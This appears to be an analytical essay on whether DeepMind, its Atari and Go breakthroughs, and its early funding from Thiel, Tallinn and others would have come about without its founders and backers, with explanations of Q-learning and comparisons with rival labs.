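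GoodAI, which Marek Rosa started in Prague, also dates from 2014. Like Hassabis, Rosa had made computer games, and he says he has wanted to build general AI since he was 15. His company's stated aim was to develop safe general AI "as fast as possible", and it had a dedicated safety team. Rosa didn't get the ambition from DeepMind, but Google bought DeepMind for hundreds of millions of dollars in early 2014, and that could easily have prompted him to start his company that year.

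### How many AGI projects there were

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has twice tried to list every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, most of them in universities or companies. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72.

They used only public information, such as research papers, websites and company databases, and counted a project as active if they found any evidence of activity in the previous three years. They left out groups that worked only on deep learning unless the groups said they were trying to build AGI. Of the 72 projects, 39 were at least partly in private companies and 15 were at least partly in universities. Most were small; 30 had about five full-time people or fewer, and some were one person's hobby.

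Most of the increase between the two totals came from a more thorough search. Fitzgerald and colleagues added the business database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that at least 70 projects had already been active in 2017. The real increase was therefore about two, with 15 projects starting and 13 stopping.

Neither total measures how many groups might have replaced DeepMind, because many of the projects began after it was famous. The table sorts some of the better-documented projects by when they started, with dates mainly from Fitzgerald and colleagues.

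| Start | Examples | Could DeepMind have inspired them? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | Soar (1981), Cyc (1984), Numenta (2005), Blue Brain (2005) | No |
| 2010–2013 | Vicarious (2010), Intelligent Artifacts (2010), Prome (2011), Xephor Solutions (2012), Monad (2013), Human Brain Project (2013) | Unlikely, since few people had heard of DeepMind |
| 2014 | NNAISENSE, GoodAI, Mind Simulation, Geometric Intelligence | Possibly |
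| 2015 onwards | OpenAI (2015), Curious AI (2015), SingularityNET (2017), Sanctuary AI (2018) | Possibly, and quite likely for some |

The projects from before 2010 are the clearest evidence that people other than DeepMind's founders wanted AGI, but most of them worked very differently from DeepMind. Cyc's staff had been building a huge store of common-sense knowledge and rules since 1984. Researchers at the University of Michigan developed Soar, a general design for a thinking program, alongside military applications. Blue Brain's scientists were trying to reconstruct a mouse brain in a computer. Several of these projects were much older than DeepMind and had shown no sign of turning into anything like it.

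Apart from Vicarious, the companies in the second row are obscure. Fitzgerald and colleagues estimate the staff of each of the other four at about 15 people or fewer. The Human Brain Project was much larger, with a billion dollars promised over ten years, mostly for neuroscience and brain simulation. It suggests that in 2013 a government could be persuaded to pay for a grand project about intelligence. But the money went to a network of universities and institutes, and the project's stated goals were to understand the brain and its diseases.

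Only six of the 72 projects had more than 30 people. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project were academic efforts to simulate brains. OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI-minded research group began in 2015 and 2017, too late to be clean evidence. The other two were DeepMind and Vicarious.

The survey also has a bias in the other direction, because Fitzgerald and colleagues looked for projects that were still active. An AGI company that opened in 2011 and ran out of money in 2013 would probably be missing. There may therefore have been more attempts around 2010 than the table suggests, though failed companies would mainly show that AGI companies were easy to start but hard to keep going.

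In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found another 39 projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little evidence of doing so, and suspected that some used the term to attract attention. Ten years earlier, using it could make a researcher look mad. DeepMind's success is one plausible reason for the change, so we can't assume that all the later projects would have done the same work without DeepMind.

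### What the other groups lacked

A defender of the founders can accept nearly all of this and reply that many people wanted AGI, but very few combined that aim with neural networks, a lot of computing power and a strong research team. Numenta had a theory of the brain but only a small staff. Goertzel wanted to build AGI but lacked the team, while Schmidhuber had a team working on neural networks but no company. Vicarious came closest, but George chose a different method.

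This reply is convincing for 2010 but weaker after 2012, once deep learning was in fashion and choosing neural networks to build AGI no longer took unusual judgement. By 2014, NNAISENSE was trying to build AGI with neural networks. DeepMind may have led Schmidhuber to found it sooner, but he had been working on neural networks long before DeepMind existed.

The reply also leaves out the researchers DeepMind had already hired. Without DeepMind, Wierstra, Graves and Silver would have been available to other employers in 2012, and so would Legg if he had never met Hassabis. Even Hutter, who had supervised Legg, was on leave at DeepMind by 2020. Some would have stayed in universities or gone to large companies to work on narrower problems. But they knew each other, several cared about general intelligence, and one investor like Moskovitz would have been enough to get a few of them working together.

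An AGI company would have existed in 2010 without DeepMind's founders, because Vicarious did. An AGI company that relied on neural networks would probably have followed by the middle of the decade. It is less certain that this company would have been large or good, since NNAISENSE still had only 15 to 30 people six years after it started. Its staff also might not have had deep reinforcement learning to work with, since DeepMind's researchers made the method famous.

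## Whether deep reinforcement learning would have arrived without DeepMind

DeepMind owed its scientific reputation mostly to DQN (Deep Q-Network), its program for playing Atari games, and to AlphaGo. If other researchers were close to matching both, an AGI lab founded a few years later could have learned deep reinforcement learning from published papers. Otherwise, it would have had to invent the method or do without it.

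### How the Atari program learned

DQN uses Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan set out in a 1992 paper. In its simplest form, the program keeps a number, Q(s, a), for every situation s and every action a that it could take there. The number estimates the total reward the program will collect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. To play, the program takes the action with the highest number. To learn, it corrects the numbers after each move with this rule:

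new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the move just made, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in it. The discount γ is a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction.

Suppose the old value is 2, the move earns a reward of 1, the discount is 0.9 and the best next value is 3. A better estimate of the move's value is then 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which is 1.7 more than the old value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program adds a tenth of that difference, so the new value is 2.17. It moves only part of the way because the reward may have been luck and the 3 is also an estimate. Over many games, the value of a reward spreads back one move at a time to the earlier moves that led to it.

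A table of these numbers works for noughts and crosses. But an Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours, so a program would hardly ever see the same screen twice and most of its table would stay empty. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network. They shrank each screen to a grey picture of 84 × 84 pixels and gave the network the last four pictures together, since a single one can't show which way a ball is moving. The network produces one Q value for each joystick action. In the example above, training would adjust the network's connections so that its output moved from 2 towards 3.7. The adjustment also changes the outputs for similar screens, so the program can play sensibly on screens it has never seen.

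This sharing between screens also makes training unstable. Consecutive screens are nearly identical, so the network can adapt too much to the most recent ones. Its moves also affect which screens it sees next. If it starts moving mostly left, it soon has few examples from the right-hand side to learn from.

The main remedy was experience replay. The program stored the last million frames, along with its actions and rewards, and trained on 32 randomly chosen moves at a time. Long-Ji Lin had used the same technique for robots in 1993. The researchers also counted every gain in score as 1 and every loss as −1 so that the same settings would suit games with very different scoring, but this meant the program couldn't tell large gains from small ones.

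### What DQN achieved

Mnih and colleagues tested DQN on seven games in 2013, training a separate network of the same design on each. The table gives the average scores of DQN and the best earlier reinforcement learning program, and the median score of an expert human who played each game for about two hours.

| Game | DQN | Best earlier reinforcement learning | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 1,743 | 7,456 |
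| Breakout | 168 | 6 | 31 |
| Enduro | 470 | 159 | 368 |
| Pong | 20 | −17 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 1,952 | 960 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 723 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 271 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the earlier programs on all seven games and the human on three. It did badly against the human on games that require long-term planning, such as Seaquest.

The full version, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in February 2015. The program beat the best earlier methods on 43 of the 49 games tested, and on 29 it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. The researchers had made the network larger and added a second, frozen copy of it to calculate the targets (the 3.7 in the example). They updated the copy only at intervals, so that the target would stay still while the network moved towards it.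 *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes the long-term strategy the program found in Breakout, which was to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks. The program made almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, success on a set of 57 Atari games came only in 2020.

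The 2013 paper has seven authors, none of them a DeepMind founder. Hassabis and Legg are among the *Nature* paper's 19 authors and are credited with helping to conceive and manage the project, but not among the four people who developed and tested the algorithms. Hassabis's interest in how the brain replays experiences may have drawn the team to experience replay, but anyone could have found the technique in Lin's report. The founders contributed to DQN mainly by picking the problem, hiring the team and paying for the work, so the question is whether those researchers, or others, would have done it somewhere else.

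### Earlier programs and what they lacked

Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon combined a neural network with reinforcement learning some twenty years earlier. It learned backgammon by playing against itself and became as good as the best humans. But its network had only one hidden layer and worked from a description of the board, not a picture. Other researchers tried the same approach on chess, Go and draughts with less success, and many decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to explore. Theorists then showed that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates could grow without limit instead of settling down. Most of the field went back to linear methods, which add up weighted features of the situation, usually chosen by hand.

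Martin Riedmiller, a German computer scientist, kept working with neural networks. His neural fitted Q iteration (2005) stored the program's experience and trained the network on all of it at once, which kept the learning stable. But each round took longer as the data grew, and according to the *Nature* paper, the method retrained its network from scratch hundreds of times. That much computation was manageable for a small network but impractical for a large one.

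In 2010 Sascha Lange and Riedmiller got this method to work from camera images on simple control tasks. They first trained a network to compress each image into a few numbers from which it could reconstruct the image, and then ran the 2005 method on those numbers. The weakness of this approach is that the network learns what to keep from each image before the rewards are used. In Breakout, for example, the ball covers only a few pixels, so a network could leave it out and still reconstruct the screen almost perfectly. DQN avoids this problem by using the rewards to train the whole network, including the layers that process the image.

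In mid-2013, a few months before DeepMind's announcement, Jan Koutník and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group in Lugano presented a network with more than a million connections that drove a car in a racing simulator from video. They used a different method, evolution, producing many variants of the network and keeping those that drove best. Evolution is a slow way to train large networks because it selects them by total score and can't use each reward to correct particular connections. The group also demonstrated the method on only one driving task, not on a range of games.

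Matthew Hausknecht, Risto Miikkulainen and Peter Stone also used evolutionary algorithms to train a separate network for each Atari game. Their best run beat DQN's best on Space Invaders, 1,720 points to 1,075, and came close on Pong, with 19 against 21. But their strongest version relied on a hand-built detector that located the objects for the network. Without it, their Pong score fell to −16. Mnih and colleagues add that these networks found one fixed sequence of moves that worked and probably couldn't have handled small changes.

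The test came from the University of Alberta. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) released free software that turned hundreds of Atari games into reinforcement learning problems. Naddaf had introduced several of the paper's methods in 2010, so the project owed little or nothing to DeepMind. The researchers wanted programs with "general competency" and cited Legg's thesis as one attempt to define it, but they lacked a good learning algorithm. Their linear methods beat simple baselines, such as random play, on 40 of 55 games, but they concluded that "much more work remains to be done".

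By the end of 2012, other researchers had published all of DQN's main parts. The last was a practical way to train large image networks, which came from AlexNet, the program that won that year's image-recognition contest. Mnih and colleagues used AlexNet's code for graphics chips (GPUs). So DeepMind built DQN about a year, perhaps less, before a comparable program would first have been easy to build.

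A lack of computing power would not have stopped a university group. In 2013, 50,000 training steps took about half an hour, and DeepMind trained on 10 million frames of each game. Even with one training step per frame, training on one game would have taken about four days. The 2015 version needed 50 million frames per game, or about five years of play in total across its 49 games. A university group would probably have stopped at a handful of games and published sooner. That would have been enough for the science, but it would have drawn less publicity.

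### What other groups did after DQN

Xiaoxiao Guo, Satinder Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an Atari program in 2014 that outscored the original DQN. They began with a planner, a program that tries out possible futures in the game software before each move. Bellemare and colleagues had already tested a planner that scored 5,132 in Seaquest, compared with 665 for their best learning program, but it took around 15 seconds per move. The Michigan group trained a network to imitate a slow planner's play, so that the network could play at full speed.

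This work built on DQN, since Guo and his colleagues set out to beat it. It is still useful evidence about a world without DQN, because their method needed a planner, Alberta's software and an image network, all of which existed by 2012, and didn't need Q-learning with a deep network. Somebody could have had the same idea without DeepMind's example, though fewer people would have been looking for it.

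The work at Berkeley is more independent. In February 2015, John Schulman and colleagues introduced trust region policy optimisation, which trains a network to choose actions directly and limits how much each update can change the network's behaviour. They used it to make simulated bodies swim, hop and walk, and to play Atari games from screen images. Two months later, Sergey Levine and colleagues described a robot whose network turned camera images into motor commands for tasks such as screwing a cap onto a bottle.

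The robot research was already under way when DQN appeared, since Levine had published the core of his training method with Vladlen Koltun in mid-2013. At that stage his networks received the positions and speeds of a simulated body, not images. The Atari games in the Berkeley paper look more like a response to DeepMind, which had made them the obvious test for a new algorithm. But the algorithm grew out of older research on improving behaviour directly, and its designers cared at least as much about walking as about Atari games. Without DQN, Berkeley would probably still have had a general method for deep reinforcement learning by 2015 or 2016, with robots as the main demonstration.

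### Go at Edinburgh, Facebook and DeepMind

Go is hard for computers because a player usually has hundreds of legal moves and it is difficult to tell who is winning. From 2006, the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations, spends more time on the promising ones and picks the move that does best. These programs reached the level of strong amateurs.

Researchers had long applied neural networks to Go too. In 2008, Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained a small one that correctly predicted an expert's next move about 35% of the time. In December 2014, two teams showed within days of each other that much deeper networks did far better.

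In Edinburgh, Clark and Storkey trained an eight-layer network to predict Go moves, using a single GPU for four days (*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, 2014). It predicted 44% of moves in one collection of games and played at an estimated 4–5 kyu without looking ahead. Maddison, Huang and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google Brain and the University of Toronto, used 12 layers and 50 GPUs and predicted 55% of moves (*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2014). They acknowledged that the Edinburgh pair had "independently adopted a similar approach". A University of Alberta course timeline, *AlphaGo evolution*, also treats the two efforts as independent.

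DeepMind's bigger budget explains only part of the gap between 44% and 55%. Clark and Storkey hid the preceding moves from their network because they wanted to know whether it could judge a position on its own merits. They also wrote that larger networks would probably do better, that the obvious next step was to add tree search, and that reinforcement learning might help. The two of them, working with one graphics card, had roughly outlined AlphaGo more than a year before DeepMind published it.

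Facebook made the next public advance with Darkforest, a Go program that was mainly the work of Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu. They started in May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), Tian and Zhu trained their network to predict the next three moves instead of one. This made it only about two percentage points more accurate than DeepMind's network, but it played much better. Against Pachi, a free Go program, on a demanding setting, DeepMind's 2014 network had won 11% of its games and Facebook's best one won 73%. With tree search added, Darkforest held a rank of 5 dan on a popular Go server and came third in a tournament in January 2016.

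AlphaGo was much stronger. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how it combined the search with two kinds of network. A policy network, trained first on human games and then by playing against itself, suggested moves. A value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the search didn't have to rely only on quick, crude playouts to the end of the game. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, training the value network took 30 million positions and 50 GPUs for a week.

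| Program | Date | Authors | Computing | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey's network | December 2014 | 2 | 1 GPU for four days | About 4–5 kyu |
| Maddison and colleagues' network | December 2014 | 4 | 50 GPUs for training | Beat GNU Go, a traditional program, in 97% of games |
| Darkforest | May 2015 to January 2016 | 2 | 4 GPUs for about two weeks of training; 44 to 64 for play | 5 dan amateur |
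| AlphaGo | October 2015 | 20 | 50 GPUs for a week for one network; 176 GPUs and 1,202 ordinary processors for play | Beat the European champion 5–0 |

Two results suggest how far ahead AlphaGo was. Facebook's Darkforest won one game and lost one against a Korean professional who gave it a head start of four stones (four free moves). Google Research's *AlphaGo* reports that AlphaGo, running on one machine, lost only one of 500 games against the leading Go programs and could beat them even after giving them the same head start. Both results put the gap at about four stones, though the opponents and conditions differed. Darkforest was about as good as the best commercial programs, such as Zen and Crazy Stone, which had taken years to reach that level by other means. So in early 2016 nobody outside DeepMind had publicly shown a program close to professional strength.

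Darkforest also doesn't show exactly what would have happened without DeepMind, because Tian and Zhu used the same data as Maddison and colleagues and borrowed their way of encoding a player's strength for the network. Without that paper, Facebook would have had only the Edinburgh result to build on. That might have delayed it by only a few months, since the main idea was the same and Tian and Zhu's own improvement mattered more than anything they borrowed.

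### The researchers DeepMind hired

Counting the rival programs of 2014 and 2015 underestimates the competition, because DeepMind had hired many of its would-be competitors or recruited them as collaborators. For example, several of the works that the 2013 paper cites as closest to DQN were by people who were by then working with DeepMind.

Riedmiller, who had come closest to DQN in 2005 and 2010, is a co-author of both DeepMind papers. Marc Bellemare and Joel Veness, who had helped build Alberta's Atari software, joined the team in time for the *Nature* paper. Their former groups did not produce a DQN, but that is weak evidence of what those groups would have done if the three researchers had stayed.

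The same is true of the five scientists most often associated with DeepMind's early work. David Silver completed a doctorate on Go at Alberta, then became a lecturer at University College London. He advised DeepMind from the beginning but joined full-time only in 2013. Volodymyr Mnih finished his doctorate at Toronto that year, on using neural networks to label aerial photographs. Koray Kavukcuoglu had worked with Yann LeCun on networks that recognise objects and pedestrians. Alex Graves and Daan Wierstra had both trained in Schmidhuber's lab, and Graves had then worked on speech recognition with Hinton in Toronto.

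Silver's record is the most suggestive evidence that deep reinforcement learning would have arrived without DeepMind. In 2012 he published a paper with Nicolas Heess and Yee Whye Teh in which a kind of neural network chose the actions in reinforcement learning. He was already advising DeepMind, so the paper isn't perfectly independent of the company, but he had a university post and could have continued the work there. He was also the obvious person to apply deep networks to Go. Aja Huang, a 6 dan player and the second author of both of DeepMind's Go papers, had also published on computer Go.

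Some of DeepMind's collaborators on Go worked outside the company. Sutskever, who had built the 2008 network, was at Google Brain when he worked on the 2014 network, and Chris Maddison was at Toronto. They trained it using a technique Google researchers had published in 2012 for spreading the work over many machines. Google could therefore have built a strong Go network in 2014 without buying DeepMind, if Sutskever had had time to work on it.

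Defenders of the founders can reply that these people were all free before DeepMind hired them, and they hadn't built DQN. Riedmiller had three years after his work on images. Mnih and Kavukcuoglu knew about vision and Silver knew about rewards, but DeepMind put them in one office with a single problem and no teaching to do. Bringing them together was a real contribution, and Hassabis's talent for recruiting probably made it happen faster. But Riedmiller's three years are weaker evidence than they seem, because AlexNet appeared only in late 2012. He had at most a year to notice that large image networks had become practical, and by then he was working with DeepMind.

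Researchers also don't need to share an employer to combine their skills. Heess, Silver and Teh combined theirs at a university, and so did the Michigan group.

Even if no single group was likely to build something like DQN in a given year, it could still have been likely that one of several would. Suppose that four groups, say Riedmiller's, Alberta's, Toronto's and Silver's in London, each had a 30% chance of doing so in any year from 2013. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one group succeeded within a year would be 76%. With a 10% chance each, it would be 34% after one year and 72% after three. The 30% and 10% figures are invented, and the chances were not really independent, because all four groups read the same papers and followed the same trends.

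### How long the delay would have been

For Atari, the most likely delay is about one year, with a plausible range of six months to three years. That puts a program like DQN between the middle of 2014 and the end of 2016. The low end assumes that Riedmiller, Silver or the Alberta group would have built on AlexNet almost at once. The high end assumes that researchers would have kept avoiding Q-learning with large networks because they feared divergence, and that progress on Atari would have had to wait for Berkeley's algorithm or for a network trained to copy a planner. A delay of more than three years seems very unlikely, because too many people were working on neighbouring problems with the same tools.

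An AGI company founded in the mid-2010s would therefore probably have had deep reinforcement learning available, but with less reason to be excited about it. A university paper on five games might have impressed only specialists.

The delay for Go would have been longer, probably about two years but possibly anywhere from one to four. A program would then have first beaten a professional in an even game between late 2016 and late 2019, most likely around late 2017. The move-predicting network would have arrived on time, because Edinburgh built one independently. Tree search was public, and somebody would have combined the two within about a year, as Facebook did. The value network is less certain, although TD-Gammon had used a small one for backgammon and Silver had worked for years on learning to evaluate Go positions.

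The scale of DeepMind's effort would have been the hard part to replace. DeepMind put 20 authors' work and hundreds of processors into Go, which earned no money, while Facebook had two main developers on the game and Edinburgh had two researchers with one graphics card. Hassabis cared about games more than most people who run companies, and he had known Silver since Cambridge. Google or Facebook could have afforded the same project, and their growing rivalry might have led one of them to fund it. But someone would have had to persuade them that Go was worth it, which would have been harder if the Atari result had come later or been less striking.

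## Whether the money would have come without Thiel, Musk and Tallinn

DeepMind had no product to sell before Google bought it, so investors paid for everything it did in its first three years, including the Atari program. The best known of them are Elon Musk, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. If nobody else would have paid for an AGI company, the lab depended on these investors as much as on its founders.

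### The first round

Hassabis picked Thiel as his investor long before they met. Thiel funded the Singularity Summit. In a 2009 talk there, he said his biggest fear was not a robot uprising but that the Singularity, a runaway improvement in machine intelligence, would take too long to come. Hodson calls Hassabis's talk at the August 2010 Summit an alibi, because he was really there to get one minute with Thiel.

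Hassabis got his chance at a party at Thiel's house. He knew Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the bishop and the knight, which players value equally despite the pieces' very different strengths. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he said later, according to Business Insider (2023). Millicosm's *Book review*, which covers Mallaby's biography but is separate from the LessWrong review, reports that Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel.

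Thiel's side put in about £1.4 million ($2.25 million) of the roughly £2 million that DeepMind raised. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that $2 million bought half the company, at a valuation of $4 million. Half is probably approximate, because at that price the other £600,000 would have bought another fifth, leaving the founders and staff with less than a third. But even a somewhat smaller stake was a lot to give up for $2 million, and founders with several offers rarely accept such terms.

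Thiel didn't make the decision alone. Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder and a partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, had championed the firm's successful investment in SpaceX and was looking for the next Elon Musk. In Mallaby's account, Thiel was interested but kept his distance, while Nosek was wildly enthusiastic. The other partners were put off by DeepMind's being in London, so Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings.

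Most venture capital firms vote on investments, and a vote could easily have blocked this one. Thiel thought that voting produced a portfolio of middling companies that nobody objected to, so he let a partner with a strong conviction go ahead. DeepMind therefore needed a partner who believed in it, at a firm whose rules let him act alone, which makes the investment look luckier than the story about chess does.

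### The later rounds

Tallinn has said that his investment fund took no part in DeepMind's first funding round (series A), although people often list him with Thiel as one of the two men who funded the company at the start. The fund invested in the next two rounds (series B and C) and ended up with about 1% of the company. Musk met Hassabis only in 2012, so his money can't explain how DeepMind began either.

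*LLM History Series*, a set of lecture slides, puts Musk's personal investment at a few hundred thousand dollars. That figure needs a stronger source, but nobody thinks Musk provided most of the money. The slides also list as investors Scott Banister, an American entrepreneur, and Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing.

Thiel, Nosek, Musk and Banister were closer to one source of money than to four investors who independently saw promise in AGI. They all had ties to PayPal and knew one another, and an investment by one of them made the next easier to get.

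Horizons was more independent, and so was David Gammon, a former investment banker who runs a family investment company, Rockspring. IQ Capital, a British venture firm, lists DeepMind among the companies Rockspring invested in and advised. Gammon was also a non-executive director of DeepMind, according to Cambridge Angels' *David Gammon*. He has chaired Frontier Developments, a Cambridge games company, so Hassabis could plausibly have met him through the games industry without help from Thiel or Yudkowsky. A family firm probably couldn't have replaced Thiel's £1.4 million, but it might have kept a smaller company in business.

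Founders Fund became less keen as the funding rounds got bigger, and its partners began to ask whether there would be a product. Hassabis told Mallaby that the question showed they didn't understand AGI, which he said would transform every product or make it obsolete. Nosek kept promising that the firm would lead the next round. The lead investor negotiates the terms and usually puts in the most money. At the last minute, Founders Fund declined to lead series C, although it still contributed.

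Thiel had lost interest by late 2012 because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The LessWrong *Book review* calls "too mainstream" a bizarre complaint for 2012. The complaint makes more sense if Thiel meant neural networks, which AlexNet had just made fashionable, rather than AGI. If so, his loss of interest is mild evidence that other investors would have funded DeepMind, since a contrarian tends to leave when he expects others to invest. DeepMind's Series C also went ahead without Founders Fund leading it, so by then the company could manage with less of Thiel's help.

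Accounts differ on how badly the company needed money by the time it sold. *Book review* describes growing financial constraints and a founder who resented the time fundraising took. Hodson, who relied mostly on anonymous insiders, writes that there was "plenty of cash on hand" and that Hassabis didn't need to sell. Both could be true, since a company can have enough for the next year and still see that its plans will cost far more than venture capitalists will pay. According to Mallaby, Google went on to spend nearly $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the following decade. No investor in the early rounds offered anything close to that.

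### Who else might have paid in 2010

"Finding initial funding for this was very hard," Hassabis recalled, in a quote on Tremendous, an angel investor's blog. The blogger says that almost every investor turned Hassabis down, and admits that he would have done the same, because DeepMind had no product, revenue or route to revenue, and its founder was inexperienced. He is wrong about the inexperience, since Hassabis had run Elixir for seven years, though its failure can't have helped.

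Investors had another good reason to refuse. A venture capital fund normally has to return its investors' money within about ten years, and DeepMind predicted in its business plan that superhuman intelligence was about twenty years away. On that schedule, the fund would close before the company achieved its goal. The money had to come from people who believed in AGI and could ignore the usual timetable, preferably people investing their own fortunes.

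Tallinn was one of a few people who already took AGI seriously by 2010 and had money to invest, in his case from Skype. He said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?* that he got to know Hassabis by walking up to him at a conference, so he didn't need Thiel to find the company. But he also said he kept his stakes in AI companies small because he didn't want to speed them up. He might have helped fund a first round, but he would have been reluctant to provide most of it.

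Vicarious raised money without Hassabis, but some of its investors also backed DeepMind. Thiel's Founders Fund invested in both companies, and Tallinn invested in both at about the same time. Both companies would have had a harder time without Thiel. The best evidence that money was available from other investors is Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Vicarious, but he made it in August 2012, two years too late for DeepMind's first round.

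DeepMind would also have had some money to operate on while it looked for other investors. The £600,000 that didn't come from Thiel's side would have paid three founders and two researchers £60,000 a year each for two years. Some of those investors may have joined only because Thiel had, so the amount could have been lower. Still, a team of that size could have produced a demonstration, and after AlexNet the technique they were pitching would have been fashionable.

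Without Thiel, the founders would have had perhaps a two-in-three chance of raising enough to start properly within eighteen months. Hassabis was persistent, as the year he spent preparing for one conversation suggests, and he needed only a couple of million pounds. The main reason for doubt is that he and Legg could have gone back to research posts while they waited for funding and then stayed in them.

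Money from other investors might have come with worse conditions. Founders Fund's partners disliked DeepMind being based in London but accepted it, whereas another American firm might have insisted on California. That would have changed whom DeepMind could hire. Hodson notes that many of its early recruits came from Europe, which Google and Facebook were focusing on less.

A more ordinary investor would also have wanted revenue. Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games, and such an investor would surely have told him to start with that. Elixir's history suggests that the games might then have taken up most of the engineers' time, delaying the research until one of them sold well. Losing Thiel would more likely have led to a smaller, later and more commercial DeepMind than to no DeepMind at all.

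### Why the sums of 2026 are a poor guide

Today's market doesn't show that somebody else would have funded DeepMind in 2010. In April 2026 Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's new company in London, raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe, according to Fortune (2026). That was nearly 500 times as much as Thiel's side put into DeepMind, and Silver's company gave up about a fifth of its shares, while DeepMind gave up roughly half. A month later Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company that Hassabis also runs, raised $2.1 billion, according to a separate Fortune (2026) article.

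Silver and Hassabis were both available to investors in 2010, and both were already very able. Since then, AI has started to work and earn money, and investors have seen what the two men can do. DeepMind supplied much of that proof. Investors who now back Silver because he led AlphaGo are relying on a record he wouldn't have had without the earlier, much smaller investment, so their generosity isn't evidence that the earlier money was easy to replace.

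The 2010 market is also a poor guide to how the lab would have survived later. Tallinn said in 2018 that AGI companies typically promised to turn basic research into a commercial advantage, and that this almost never worked. In his view, the most successful AI groups had been in universities or in protected parts of rich companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised enormous sums as independent companies, but they had language models to sell. If DeepMind had refused Google in 2014, it would have had no comparable product, only programs that played Atari games.

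### Tallinn's displacement argument

Tallinn invested in DeepMind because AI frightened him. In March 2009 he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at San Francisco airport, looking for holes in the argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and didn't find any. He then invested in companies that might build such AI, aiming to "displace money that doesn't care", as he put it in Semafor's April 2023 article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

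The displacement argument holds that a safety-minded investor does no harm, or some good, by taking a place that a careless investor would have filled. This is reasonable because investors ask for different things. Tallinn told founders that he was investing his own money, had no boss and could give up profits, so he would never push them into something like a defence contract. Founders Fund's partners, however, were already asking DeepMind for a product.

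The argument that Tallinn displaced a careless investor works only if the round would have filled without him. If another investor was waiting, DeepMind would have got the same money at the same time, so Tallinn didn't speed it up. If nobody was waiting, he displaced no one, and his money helped DeepMind grow faster. His investment can't have fully displaced a careless one and also added its full amount to DeepMind's funding, so neither he nor his critics can claim both.

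Nobody knows whether another investor would have taken Tallinn's share, so it is better to think in probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was an 80% chance of this happening, and that DeepMind would otherwise have lost three months finding someone. Tallinn then sped up the lab by an expected 20% of three months, or about eighteen days. That has to be weighed against the 80% chance that he kept out somebody less concerned about safety. The 80% figure is probably not too high, since his stake was 1% and Founders Fund and others were also funding the company.

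The weak point of this defence is that the displaced investor still has his money. If he invests it in a rival AI company, Tallinn has made DeepMind's shareholders a little more careful, but the field receives as much money from careless investors as before, plus Tallinn's. Vicarious, for example, was raising money in the same years. DeepMind could also have made the round slightly bigger and accepted both investments, in which case Tallinn displaced nobody and sped the company up.

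If Tallinn took the place of a careless investor, the benefit depends on what he did with that place. He became a board member and a friend of Hassabis, which gave him a lot of access for a 1% stake. But his formal influence ended when Google bought all the shares in January 2014, only a few years after he had invested. His share of the price was about $4–6.5 million if he held exactly 1%, and he gives large sums to research on the dangers of AI. A careless investor would probably have spent the money on something else, so the fact that it went to Tallinn may be the most solid benefit of the investment.

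"Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor in 2023, after Anthropic and other labs he had funded declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. He complained that people in the labs worried in private but avoided any public step to address the problem. He was also uneasy about having led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, which he called "proliferation," because even a careful new lab adds to the competition.

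Tallinn's verdict covers a strategy of investing more than $100 million in over 100 companies, so it isn't mainly about DeepMind, and it concerns his influence. The labs' refusal to sign suggests that a friendly shareholder can't make a company slow down, but it doesn't show whether careless investors would have taken his place. The worry about proliferation is more serious for Anthropic, where he led the first big round, than for DeepMind, where he was a small investor in a company that already existed.

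### Yudkowsky's introduction and Altman's claim

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting many people interested in it and by helping DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion. He also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, a phrase Alton quotes in *The end is nigh* (*The Spectator*). The compliment was barbed, since Yudkowsky has spent two decades warning that AGI could kill everyone and wants companies such as Altman's to stop.

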